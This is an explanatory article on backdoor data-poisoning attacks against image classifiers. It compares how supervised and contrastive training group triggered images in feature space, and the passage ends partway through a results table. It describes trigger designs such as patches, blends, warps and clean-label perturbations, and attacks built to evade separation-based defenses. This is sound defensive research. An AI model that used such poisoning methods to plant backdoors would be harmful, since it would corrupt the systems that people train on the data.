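# How Supervised and Self-Supervised Training Group Backdoored Images in Feature Space

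## Backdoor attacks, feature space and two ways to train an encoder

A backdoor attack on an image classifier is a form of data poisoning. The attacker adds a fixed pattern, the trigger, to a small share of the training images. A network trained on this data classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns any image with the trigger to a class the attacker chose, the target class. Anyone who trains on images collected by other people runs this risk, and testing on ordinary images does not reveal the backdoor. Many defenses therefore examine the numbers the network computes internally for each image. This method lets a defender find and delete the triggered images if they form a separate group, but it fails if they mix with clean images of the target class. Which happens seems to depend on how the network was trained, particularly on whether the training used labels.

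CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. In the main experiments of *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) poisoned 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images. They stamped a square of 2 by 2 pixels onto each of these images and changed its label to class 3, which is "cat". An airplane and a truck that both have the square are therefore both labelled "cat".

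Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network with 18 layers, on the poisoned images in two ways. The first run used images and labels together for 200 passes through the data. The resulting network classified 94.92% of ordinary test images correctly, but it classified every stamped test image from the other nine classes as a cat. For the second run, they removed all the labels and trained for 1,000 passes with SimCLR, a method that compares altered copies of images. A network trained this way outputs a list of numbers for each image instead of a class. When they plotted those numbers for both networks, the stamped images formed their own cluster after training with labels. After training without labels, the stamped images were near ordinary images with the same content, so stamped airplanes were near ordinary airplanes.

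### Encoder, classifier head and feature space

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The encoder, $f$, takes in the pixels of an image $x$ and puts out a feature vector $h = f(x)$, which for a ResNet-18 is a list of 512 numbers. The classifier head is much smaller, often a single layer. It gives each class $k$ a score

$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k,$$

where $w_k$ is a list of 512 weights for that class, $b_k$ is a constant, and the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

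Each feature vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space called the feature space. Two images are close in this space when the straight-line distance or the angle between their vectors is small. The head gives nearby images nearly the same scores. If two images have vectors $h$ and $h'$, their scores for class $k$ differ by $w_k \cdot (h - h')$, which is at most the length of $w_k$ times the distance between the points.

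Two images can lie far apart in feature space and still both be classified as cats. A stamped airplane that the network classifies as a cat may therefore sit among the clean cats (entanglement) or in a separate region far from them where the head also scores "cat" highest (a trigger cluster). The predictions are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires inspecting the feature vectors.

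### What a t-SNE plot shows

A 512-dimensional feature space can't be plotted directly, so papers on this subject usually show a t-SNE plot, using a method that Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008. For each image, t-SNE converts distances in feature space into probabilities, which are high for near neighbours and almost zero for everything else. It then places one dot per image on a plane, computes similar probabilities from the distances between dots, and moves the dots until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. Separating two close neighbours increases the measured mismatch much more than placing two unrelated images side by side.

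A t-SNE plot is thus fair evidence of which images are neighbours in feature space, but weak evidence of most other things a reader might see in it. The method adjusts its distance scale to the local density around each image, so a tight group and a loose one can appear the same size. The gap between two clumps has no fixed relation to their distance in feature space. Changing the random start or the setting for the number of neighbours can rearrange the clumps or split one in two.

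Huang and colleagues also plotted all the poisoned samples for the network trained with labels, but only 30% of them for the SimCLR network. Both plots include a tenth of the clean samples. The difference in sampling could explain some of the difference in how solid the cluster of triggered images looks, but it probably wouldn't explain why triggered airplanes appear among the clean airplanes.

Counting neighbours in the full feature space avoids the flattening. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) use such a count to support their t-SNE plots in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. They pool 800 clean images from each class with 800 triggered images. For each of 1,000 other clean images from the target class, they then find the nearest neighbours in this pool. Their entanglement ratio is the share of these neighbours that carry the trigger. CIFAR-10 has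 ten classes, so triggered images make up one eleventh of the pool, and neighbours drawn at random would give a ratio of about 9%. A trigger cluster far from the target class would give a ratio near zero.

### Four attacks and two measures of success

Backdoor attacks differ in their triggers and in whether they change the labels. A poison-label attack changes the labels of its poisoned samples to the target class, as in the example of the stamped airplane. A clean-label attack adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label remains correct and checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack. Three poison-label attacks and one clean-label attack recur throughout the literature.

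*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the patch attack. It put a bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner of images of handwritten digits and changed their labels to suit the attack. The attack also worked in the physical world, where the backdoored network classified a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The Blended attack spreads a faint picture over the whole image. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) computes each poisoned image as $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $x$ is the original, $k$ is the overlay (a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise) and $\alpha$ is the blend ratio. An attacker can keep $\alpha$ low in the training data, which someone might inspect, and raise it at test time, when a stronger overlay works better.

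*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image instead of adding anything to it. It draws random shifts on a 4-by-4 grid of points, smooths them into a slight distortion of the whole image, and uses that one distortion as the trigger. Networks trained on it tended to pick up pixel-level traces of the warping, so the attack also includes correctly labeled images with other random warps, which forces the network to learn the trigger warp specifically.

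The label-consistent attack is the clean-label one. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, first tried only adding a patch to images of the target class. This failed for nearly every class, even at 25% poisoning, because a network that can recognise a cat by its ears and fur need not rely on the square patch. They therefore made the images harder to recognise before adding the patch, either with a small adversarial perturbation (pixel changes computed to mislead a classifier) or by using a generative model to blend them towards another class.

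In a clean-label attack, the content of every poisoned sample belongs to the target class. Poisoned training samples may therefore lie near the target class because of their content alone, so triggered test images from other classes are more informative about the trigger's effect.

Two numbers measure whether an attack worked. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images from other classes that it assigns to the target class:

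$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[\,C(T(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t\,\right],$$

where $C$ is the trained classifier, $T$ adds the trigger to image $x$, $y$ is the true class and $y_t$ the target class. The condition leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway, since they would count as successes without any backdoor. An honest network with 95% accuracy spreads its errors over nine wrong classes, so on average it sends only about half a per cent of the images from other classes to any given one. The table gives the results of Huang and colleagues for a ResNet-18 trained with labels on CIFAR-10, without any defense.

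| Attack | Trigger | Labels | Share of training set poisoned | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 × 2 square | changed | 5% | 94.92% | 100% |
| Blended | Hello Kitty, $\alpha = 0.1$ | changed | 5% | 94.14% | 98.25% |
| WaNet | smooth warp | changed | 5% | 94.29% | 98.64% |
| Label-consistent | 2 × 2 square on perturbed images | correct | 2.5% | 94.90% | 99.33% |

The 2.5% in the last row is a quarter of all the cat images. In the original BadNets and WaNet papers, the attacker also runs the training, whereas Huang and colleagues let the attacker change only the data. Their setting is the relevant one here because only a defender who controls the training can choose between two ways of doing it.

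Both measures apply to a complete classifier. An encoder trained without labels has no ASR until someone fits a head to it, and the ASR then depends on both the encoder and the labels used to fit the head.

### Training with labels

End-to-end supervised training adjusts the encoder and the head together to lower the cross-entropy loss. For $n$ training images it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\exp(w_{y_i}\cdot h_i + b_{y_i})}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(w_k\cdot h_i + b_k)}.$$

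Here $h_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$, $y_i$ is its label in the training set, which may be wrong, and $K$ is the number of classes, ten in CIFAR-10. The head has weights $w$ and constants $b$. The fraction turns the ten scores into a probability for the labelled class, and the loss is small when that probability is close to one.

For a stamped airplane, $y_i$ is "cat", so the loss falls when the encoder gives the image a vector with a high cat score. For the thousands of unstamped airplanes, it falls when their vectors have a high airplane score. The square is the only regular difference between the two sets, so training pushes the encoder to detect it. The formula has no term for the distance between the stamped airplanes and the real cats, so the stamped airplanes can be anywhere in feature space that gives a high enough cat score.

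### Training without labels

Self-supervised training has to find its targets in the images themselves. In SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, the targets come from augmentation. The procedure takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two randomly altered views of each, by cropping and resizing, flipping, distorting the colours and sometimes blurring. The encoder turns each of the $2N$ views into a feature vector $h$, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns $h$ into a shorter vector $z$. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image the loss is

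$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}_{[k\neq i]}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}.$$

The function $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{[k\neq i]}$ is 0 when $k = i$ and 1 otherwise, so no view is compared with itself. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the loss depend more on the other views most similar to view $i$. The total loss averages $\ell_{i,j}$ over all such pairs in both orders. It falls when the two views of one image move together and when views of different images move apart. With the batch of 512 images that Huang and colleagues used, each view has one partner and 1,022 views to move away from.

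This procedure uses no labels, so a stamped airplane's false label has no effect. Its partner is another view of the same stamped airplane. Two clean cats count as different images, and the loss pushes them apart just as it does a cat and a truck. Images of one class still end up close enough together that a linear head fitted to a frozen SimCLR encoder reached 94.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.1% for a supervised network of the same design (a ResNet-50, larger than the network in the running example). After training, SimCLR discards the projection head and uses $h$ as the feature vector, so the loss shapes the feature space only indirectly, through the projection head.

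The two losses have similar forms. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, note that a contrastive loss is the log loss of a softmax classifier that tries to identify the matching view. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) derives a similar loss from a supervised starting point. The main difference for backdoors is where the targets come from. An attacker can assign false labels in supervised training, but can only choose which images carry the trigger in contrastive training.

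Two other label-free methods appear often in backdoor experiments. MoCo, by He and colleagues, pushes each image's vector away from a queue of vectors from earlier batches, so it does not need very large batches. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the queued vectors. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) proposed BYOL, which trains a network to predict the output of its own slow-moving average for another view of the same image, without pushing any vectors apart.

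### Two views of the trigger cluster

Huang and colleagues argue that the trigger cluster is "mostly due to the end-to-end supervised training paradigm", because labels tie the trigger to the target class, whereas an encoder trained without them places triggered images by their content. Li and colleagues argue that label-free training can learn the trigger too and changes only where triggered images go, since attacks built for contrastive training mix them with clean images of the target class. Reviews such as *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) now commonly start from the premise that contrastive encoders can carry backdoors.

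## The view that labels create the trigger cluster

Huang and colleagues explain the trigger cluster in two steps. A large network has more capacity than it needs to fit the ordinary images, so it can also learn features that respond to the trigger. Training the encoder and head jointly on labels then pulls the poisoned samples together and links the trigger features to the target class. The second step needs labels, so their defense trains the encoder without them.

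### The four-panel comparison

Their evidence is four t-SNE plots, one for each combination of two attacks and two training methods. The attacks were BadNets and the label-consistent attack, both with the 2 by 2 square and with "cat" as the target class. In the label-consistent attack, the adversarial perturbation altered each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The feature vectors came from the last residual unit of the ResNet-18, the final block of layers before the head.

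| Attack | Trained with labels, 200 passes | Trained with SimCLR, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Poisoned samples form their own cluster | Poisoned samples lie near clean images of their source class |
| Label-consistent | Poisoned samples form their own cluster | Poisoned samples lie near clean cats |

The bottom right panel is weak evidence for grouping by content, because all its poisoned samples are cats. Grouping by content and entanglement would look different only in the BadNets panel, where the source and target classes differ.

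The bottom left panel is more surprising because the stamped cats separate from the unstamped cats even though both are correctly labeled as cats. A trigger cluster therefore doesn't require false labels. The stamped cats probably separate because the perturbation leaves the square as the easiest way to fit the label. But the poisoned samples also share the perturbation itself, which could account for part of the cluster. Plotting stamped test images without the perturbation would show whether it does, but the plots contain only training images.

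The two training methods differ in more than their use of labels. The supervised run used random crops and flips. SimCLR added colour distortion and blurring, used batches four times as large and trained for five times as many passes. Huang and colleagues themselves argue that strong augmentation damages the trigger and makes it hard to learn, which would explain the SimCLR panels without reference to labels. The plots show that switching from one whole procedure to the other moved the triggered images, but not how much of the move came from removing the labels.

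### The pull of a shared label

The case for labels is stronger if the supervised loss itself can be shown to gather the poisoned samples. Written with the class scores $s_k$, the cross-entropy loss of one image with label $y$ is

$$\ell = -s_y + \log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(s_k).$$

A small change in the feature vector $h$ changes the score $s_k$ in proportion to $w_k$. Differentiating the first term gives $-w_y$. Differentiating the logarithm gives an average of all the class weights, each weighted by the probability $p_k$ that the network currently assigns to that class. The gradient is therefore

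$$\nabla_h \ell = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k w_k - w_y.$$

Training moves $h$ in the opposite direction, which is

$$-\nabla_h \ell = (1-p_y)\,w_y - \sum_{k\neq y} p_k w_k.$$

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, call the first term the pull and the second the push. The pull moves the vector towards the weights of its labelled class, and the push moves it away from the weights of the other classes.

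Early in training, the network might give a stamped airplane labelled "cat" a 90% chance of being an airplane and a 2% chance of being a cat. The pull is then $0.98\,w_{\text{cat}}$, and the largest part of the push is $-0.90\,w_{\text{airplane}}$. A stamped truck at the same stage has the same pull, but its push is mostly $-0.90\,w_{\text{truck}}$. Both vectors therefore move toward a higher cat score, while the airplane and truck scores that distinguished them fall. The pull and push both shrink as the network fits the labels. At a cat probability of 99%, the pull is $0.01\,w_{\text{cat}}$.

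The encoder can't move these vectors one by one, because every image passes through the same parameters. To raise the cat score of stamped airplanes but not of clean ones, it has to respond to the square. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) used this reasoning to explain why a classifier would amplify the trigger. They compared 5,000 clean images of a class with 500 poisoned samples with the same label. When they projected the images onto the direction in which they vary most, the two groups separated in the learned features but not in the raw pixels.

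In one of their experiments, the poisoned samples were images of cars with a single brown pixel added, labelled as cats. Adding them to the clean cats raised the largest singular value of the feature vectors, which measures variation along their main direction, from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. Most of the new variation was therefore along one direction, as we would expect if the network amplified the trigger. But all the poisoned samples were cars, so the difference between cars and cats could also have contributed.

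Because the probabilities add up to one, the gradient can be rewritten as $\sum_k p_k(w_k - w_y)$, which combines nine differences between class weights when there are ten classes. The loss therefore acts directly on at most nine of the 512 feature dimensions and leaves the rest undetermined. The shared pull explains why stamped images reach a high cat score, but not why they would stay apart from real cats.

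### How strong the trigger must be

Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, approach the question through the trigger's strength. They consider a linear classifier that computes its scores directly from pixels. Let $x$ be a clean image of source class $s$, let $\Delta$ be the pattern that the attacker adds, and let $t$ be the target class. Suppose the classifier fits every training image with a margin of at least $\tau$, meaning that the score of the labelled class exceeds every other score by $\tau$ or more. For the poisoned version of $x$ this gives

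$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot(x+\Delta) \geq \tau.$$

If the classifier also assigns the clean version to its true class with the same margin, then

$$(w_s - w_t)\cdot x \geq \tau.$$

Adding the two inequalities removes $x$ and leaves

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot\Delta \geq 2\tau.$$

The trigger has to cancel the lead the content gives the source class and then give the target class an equal lead. Wang and colleagues write that this "loosely suggests" a stronger tie between trigger and target class than between ordinary content and true class. Their caution is reasonable because $2\tau$ and $\tau$ are both lower bounds, and the quantity with the higher lower bound can still be the smaller of the two.

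Rearranged, the first inequality alone requires the trigger's contribution to exceed the content's lead by at least $\tau$ on every poisoned sample. In a linear model, a fixed added pattern contributes the same amount to each image, so that amount must exceed the largest lead in the poisoned set by at least $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 4 and the content of three stamped airplanes favours "airplane" by 4, 6 and 10, the trigger must contribute at least 14 to all three.

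In a deep network, the trigger makes no such fixed contribution, because the network's response to it can vary with the rest of the image. Wang and colleagues mapped the pixels that most influenced a backdoored deep network's decision on one triggered test image, and found that the influence was concentrated on the trigger. The map illustrates the idea, but a single image can't establish how often it holds.

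A linear classifier on pixels also has no learned feature space, so applying the argument to clusters requires an encoder. Suppose the encoder outputs only two numbers, a content value and a trigger value, and the head gives each a weight of 1. The lead of "cat" over "airplane" is then the sum of the two values. Let $\tau$ again be 4.

Clean cats are at (4, 0), which gives "cat" a lead of 4. Clean airplanes are at (−4, 0), which gives "airplane" a lead of 4. If a stamped airplane keeps its content value of −4, it needs a trigger value of 8, which is $2\tau$, to give "cat" the same lead as a clean cat does. That puts it at (−4, 8). The head then gives stamped airplanes and clean cats the same lead, although they are $\sqrt{8^2+8^2}$, or about 11.3, apart and clean airplanes are 8 from clean cats.

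This is a trigger cluster, and a label and a margin are enough to produce it if we assume that the stamped airplane keeps its content value. But any point where the two values add up to 4 would fit the label equally well.

| Position of stamped airplanes | Lead of "cat" | Distance from clean cats | What happened to the content value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−4, 8) | 4 | 11.3 | unchanged |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 5.7 | erased |
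| (2, 2) | 4 | 2.8 | partly replaced by that of a cat |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | fully replaced by that of a cat |

The loss is the same in all four rows, and in each row the trigger raises the lead by 8, from −4 to 4. The $2\tau$ result therefore constrains the scores but not the position, and even the last row, where the entanglement is complete, satisfies it. Achieving this loss requires a shared label but not a separate cluster.

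One argument even supports the last row. Late in supervised training, after a network has fitted its training labels, the feature vectors of each class tend to move towards the class mean, an effect called neural collapse. Granziol (2026) argues in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* that poisoned samples should move towards the mean of the class they are labelled as, and so end up close to clean images of the target class.

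He checked this on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer residual network, 1% poisoning and "airplane" as the target class. The means of the nine other classes were between 5.1 and 6.2 from the mean of the clean airplanes. Adding the trigger to their images reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8. In the example, the trigger instead moves images from a distance of 8 to 11.3. The example's first row therefore describes this network poorly, because here the trigger moved images most of the way to the target class.

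The same measurements also suggest some separation between triggered and clean images. Airplanes with the trigger already had the right content, yet their mean lay 1.9 from that of the clean airplanes, further than the mean of any other class's triggered images. The trigger evidently shifted the images itself. Clean airplanes typically lay about 2.2 from their own mean, and the triggered images of each class were packed more tightly than the clean ones. These figures fit a mixture of triggered and clean images, but they also fit a compact group just to one side of the clean airplanes. Distinguishing between the two would require counting neighbours.

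### Why different source classes merge

The example has only one source class, but the BadNets attack stamped images from nine, and all of them ended up in one cluster. A fixed shift can't produce that result. Suppose the trigger adds the same vector $v$ to the features of every image, so that $f(T(x)) = f(x) + v$. For two images $x$ and $x'$,

$$f(T(x)) - f(T(x')) = f(x) - f(x').$$

Airplanes with the trigger would be exactly as far from trucks with the trigger as clean airplanes are from clean trucks. The images with the trigger would form nine groups, in the same arrangement as the clean images but shifted in feature space.

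*Information Blackhole* (2026) reports a similar pattern in backdoored networks that reconstruct three-dimensional shapes from sets of points. Under one attack, the triggered shapes occupied a separate region but still formed local groups by source class within it. Separation from clean data and merging across source classes are therefore distinct effects, so an explanation of one need not explain the other.

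The account explains a single cluster only if the encoder also suppresses an image's content when the trigger is present. Stamped airplanes and stamped trucks would then both lose their content values and meet at a point like (0, 4). The push term in the gradient gives some reason to expect this, since it lowers the airplane score of stamped airplanes and the truck score of stamped trucks. But the term fades once the model fits the labels, and it can stop having an effect well before the features lose all trace of the source class.

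Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) provide direct evidence for the premise in *Demon in the Variant*. They poisoned GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs, and varied the number of source classes that supplied the poisoned samples. They then added the trigger to images of every class and counted how many the network assigned to the target class.

| Source classes used for poisoning | Poisoned samples | Triggered images of all classes assigned to the target |
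|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 54.6% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 67.1% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 83.1% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 95.8% |

Ten times as many samples from one class helped the attack much less than spreading them over ten classes. The labels could explain this difference. When the trigger appears on only one kind of sign, the network can learn to predict the false label from the trigger and the sign together. When it appears on ten kinds of sign that all have the same false label, the kind of sign no longer helps to predict that label, but the trigger still does.

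When the trigger was added to images that belonged to no class, the network also assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target class, so the trigger was nearly sufficient by itself. Tang and colleagues then plotted the feature vectors along their two main directions of variation. Triggered images from two source classes could not be fully separated, though they remained distinct from clean images of the target class. Li and colleagues defend the opposing view of self-supervised encoders, but they too find that supervised models discard the content of triggered images.

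A shared label does not generally erase differences in content from the feature vectors. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) combined the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained a network on the five labels until it converged. The feature vectors within each pair seemed to have collapsed, yet a clustering method could still recover the original ten classes from the small differences that remained. The network must recognise each class in a pair by its own content, because the two classes have no common pattern comparable to the trigger shared by a stamped airplane and a stamped truck.

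The missing premise is thus partly that, in the training data, the trigger predicts the target label more easily or more reliably than the content does. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) explicitly make a similar assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training image with that feature changes the model's output on other images that have it. They defend the assumption by pointing out that any stronger feature would itself make a more effective trigger.

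This premise makes the argument of Huang and colleagues more plausible but narrows its scope. False labels can make the trigger the best predictor of the target class, and a network that relies on the trigger needs little of the stamped image's other content. If the attacker arranges the data so that this content still matters, supervised training does not necessarily produce a single cluster.

### Supervised training without a clear cluster

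All-to-all attacks are one such case. They give triggered images from each class the label of a different class, so a triggered airplane might be labelled a car and a triggered car a bird. The network has to recognise the content to fit these labels. *FLARE* (2024) plots features from shallow, middle and deep layers of networks backdoored this way. With a BadNets patch, the poisoned samples were separate in shallow and middle layers, but less so in deeper ones. With WaNet's smooth warp, most layers showed no evident separation. All of these networks were trained with labels, so the result fits the idea that the way labels relate to content affects the grouping.

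The form of the trigger also matters. Wang and colleagues tested activation clustering, a defense that splits the feature vectors of a class into two groups and removes the suspicious one. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the ASR of a patch attack from 98.4% to 3.2%. Against a faint chessboard pattern spread over the whole image, the ASR stayed at 100%, and against WaNet it was 68.9%, compared with 67.6% without a defense. They conclude that supervised encoders can place images with such global triggers close to clean images of the target class. This evidence is indirect, since a detector can fail for other reasons, but it is a reason to doubt that the BadNets plot is typical of every trigger.

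The dataset seems to make a difference too. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) compared the spread of feature vectors within each class to the distances between class means, counting poisoned samples as members of the target class. On the traffic signs, this ratio rose from 0.16 without poisoning to 1.35 at 5% poisoning and 5.06 at 20%, as a separate group inside the target class would cause. On CIFAR-10, the paper found no significant difference between clean and backdoored networks. However, the measure averages over all classes and could miss a small displacement within one of them.

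Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) provide the clearest counterexample in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They trained ResNet-20 networks on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and calculated a silhouette score for the feature vectors of the target class. The score compares an image's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. It is near 1 when poisoned and clean samples are well separated and near 0 when they overlap. Six established attacks scored between 0.26 (the blended overlay) and 0.47 (the BadNets patch). Supervised training on standard attacks therefore normally produces some separation, as Huang and colleagues observed.

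Qi and colleagues then showed that an attacker who controls only some of the training data can suppress much of it. Two attacks designed to do this had scores of 0.11 and 0.09 and still achieved an ASR of 76.5% and 97.5%. The victim trained the encoder and head together on labels as usual, so end-to-end supervised training does not always produce a distinct trigger cluster. The suppression weakened considerably when the number of poisoned samples grew to around a thousand. Even in the successful attacks, a linear boundary fitted with knowledge of which samples were poisoned still revealed a difference between poisoned and clean samples.

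## Why contrastive training can group triggered images by content

SimCLR's loss uses no labels, so it doesn't pull a stamped airplane towards the cats. But it does push apart any two different images, including a stamped airplane and a clean one. If stamped and clean airplanes still end up close together in feature space, something must outweigh that push.

Wang and colleagues attribute this grouping to the small size of the trigger. An image and its triggered copy differ only by a few pixels or a faint pattern, so they expect an encoder trained without labels to give both nearly the same features. This can't be the whole reason, because a supervised encoder often maps the same two images to very different features. A small change in the pixels stays small in the features only if training doesn't push the encoder to amplify it.

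### How a stamped airplane reaches the clean ones

A more specific reason is that the loss pulls together two views of the same image, even when only one contains the trigger. Suppose one crop of a stamped airplane shows the nose and the square, and the other shows the tail without the square. Pulling them together encourages the encoder to give parts of an airplane similar vectors with or without the square. The tail crop also looks much like crops of clean airplanes. Because the same encoder processes every view, similar crops tend to get similar vectors whichever image they came from. The tail crop therefore tends to end up near the clean airplanes, and the loss pulls the crop with the square toward them too.

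HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, turn such chains into a graph. Its points are all the views that augmentation could produce. The link between two views $x$ and $x'$ has the weight

$$w_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\left[A(x\mid\bar{x})\,A(x'\mid\bar{x})\right],$$

where $A(x\mid\bar{x})$ is the probability that augmenting the image $\bar{x}$ gives the view $x$. The weight is the chance of getting exactly this pair from a randomly drawn image. The graph covers every image that could occur, because two images in a training set almost never share an identical view.

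They then study a contrastive loss that is easier to analyse than SimCLR's and gives features of similar quality:

$$L(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)\cdot f(x^-)\right)^2\right].$$

Here $x^+$ is a second view of the image that produced $x$, and $x^-$ is a view of an independently drawn image. Minimizing the loss brings $f(x)\cdot f(x')$ as close to $w_{xx'}/(w_x w_{x'})$ as the number of feature dimensions allows, where $w_x$ is the overall probability of view $x$. This ratio compares how often two views occur as a pair with how often they would by chance. An encoder with a few hundred dimensions can't reproduce every link, so it keeps the broadest patterns, which are groups of views with many links to each other and few to other views. Spectral clustering, an older method for dividing graphs, finds groups in the same way.

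Their main theorem bounds the error of a linear head fitted to the true classes. If the features have more than twice as many dimensions as the graph has clusters, the error is at most about $\varepsilon/\kappa^2$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best classifier given only a single view, and $\kappa$ is large when no cluster splits easily in two. Most views of a stamped airplane still show an airplane, so $\varepsilon$ should stay small on a poisoned dataset.

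But the theorem allows one class to occupy several clusters. If each of the ten classes formed one cluster and the stamped images of nine classes formed nine more, 39 dimensions would be enough for the 19 clusters, and a ResNet-18 has 512. The theorem therefore guarantees that a head can identify the content of a stamped airplane, whether or not the image lies near the clean airplanes.

### When triggered images join their source class

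A later extension of this theory does cover distances. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked why contrastive features learned on both sketches and photographs let a classifier trained only on labelled sketches recognise photographs. Their simplest example has four groups: clock sketches, clock photographs, butterfly sketches and butterfly photographs. Clean and stamped images of airplanes and trucks can be grouped the same way, with the presence or absence of the square replacing the difference between sketch and photograph.

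Four numbers describe how often augmentation links the groups. Let $\rho$ be the strength of links within a group, $\alpha$ between groups that differ only in the square, $\beta$ between groups that differ only in content, and $\gamma$ between groups that differ in both. Their analysis assumes that $\rho$ is the largest and $\gamma$ the smallest. With three feature dimensions, the first is then the same for every image, the second encodes the square and the third encodes the content. Apart from a common scale, the distances from the stamped airplanes are

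$$d(\text{clean airplanes}) = 2\sqrt{\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma}, \qquad d(\text{stamped trucks}) = 2\sqrt{\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma}.$$

The first distance is smaller exactly when $\alpha > \beta$. So stamped airplanes are closer to clean airplanes when two views of one image are more likely to differ only in the square than only in the content. The table gives an example of each case.

| $\rho$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Distance to clean airplanes | Distance to stamped trucks | Distance to clean trucks |
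|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 5.1 | 8.7 |

The second row is the beginning of a trigger cluster, produced without labels. The example is idealised because it has equal numbers of stamped and clean images, and it links stamped airplanes to stamped trucks no more strongly than clean airplanes to clean trucks. In a real poisoned dataset, few images are stamped. Two tight crops around the same square also look alike whatever surrounds it, which would favour a trigger cluster.

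Shen and colleagues also tested whether the links matter by training only on images that clearly belonged to one domain, leaving out the ambiguous ones that connect the two. Accuracy on the unlabelled domain fell by 4% to 16% compared with training on random subsets of the same size. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) applies the same principle, that no sample should be isolated from the others of its class, to training on several domains at once.

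In both rows of the table, the four groups remain distinct, and one dimension still encodes the square. For a larger random version of the model, Shen and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can tell the two domains apart. They found the same in real features from DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and other pictures, where a classifier told two domains apart with an average error of 7.5%, about the same as for two classes (7.0%). A stamped airplane can therefore lie near the clean airplanes while its vector still encodes the square, and a head fitted to false labels might use that information.

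von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, reach a sharper conclusion from stronger assumptions. They write an image as $x = g(c, s)$, where augmentation never changes $c$ and may change $s$. Under their assumptions, contrastive training recovers $c$, up to an invertible transformation, and discards $s$. They call $c$ "content", but it includes anything that both views always share. A square that crops sometimes remove belongs to $s$, whereas a trigger that survives every augmentation belongs to $c$ together with the airplane. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) relies on this second possibility, on the hypothesis that a rigid patch looks nearly the same in both views and so is easy to learn.

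The division into $c$ and $s$ has no intermediate cases, so a trigger that disappeared from one view in a thousand would count as $s$, although its disappearance would hardly affect the loss. The proof also assumes continuous quantities, whereas a square trigger is either present or absent. The graph seems more useful here because it gives a graded prediction. The more often augmentation removes or alters the trigger, the more closely triggered images should approach their source class.

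### The neighbours of poisoned samples

Wang and colleagues measured the grouping by comparing each image's label with those of its neighbours. They poisoned 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a 3-by-3-pixel noise patch and trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR for 1,000 passes. They then found each training image's 2,500 nearest neighbours, half the size of a class, and kept the image only if its label matched the most common label among them. They measured distances after the projection head, where the loss acts directly, while Huang and colleagues plotted the features before it.

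| Encoder | Rule | Clean images kept | Poisoned samples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | vote of the neighbours | 88.95% | 3.2% |
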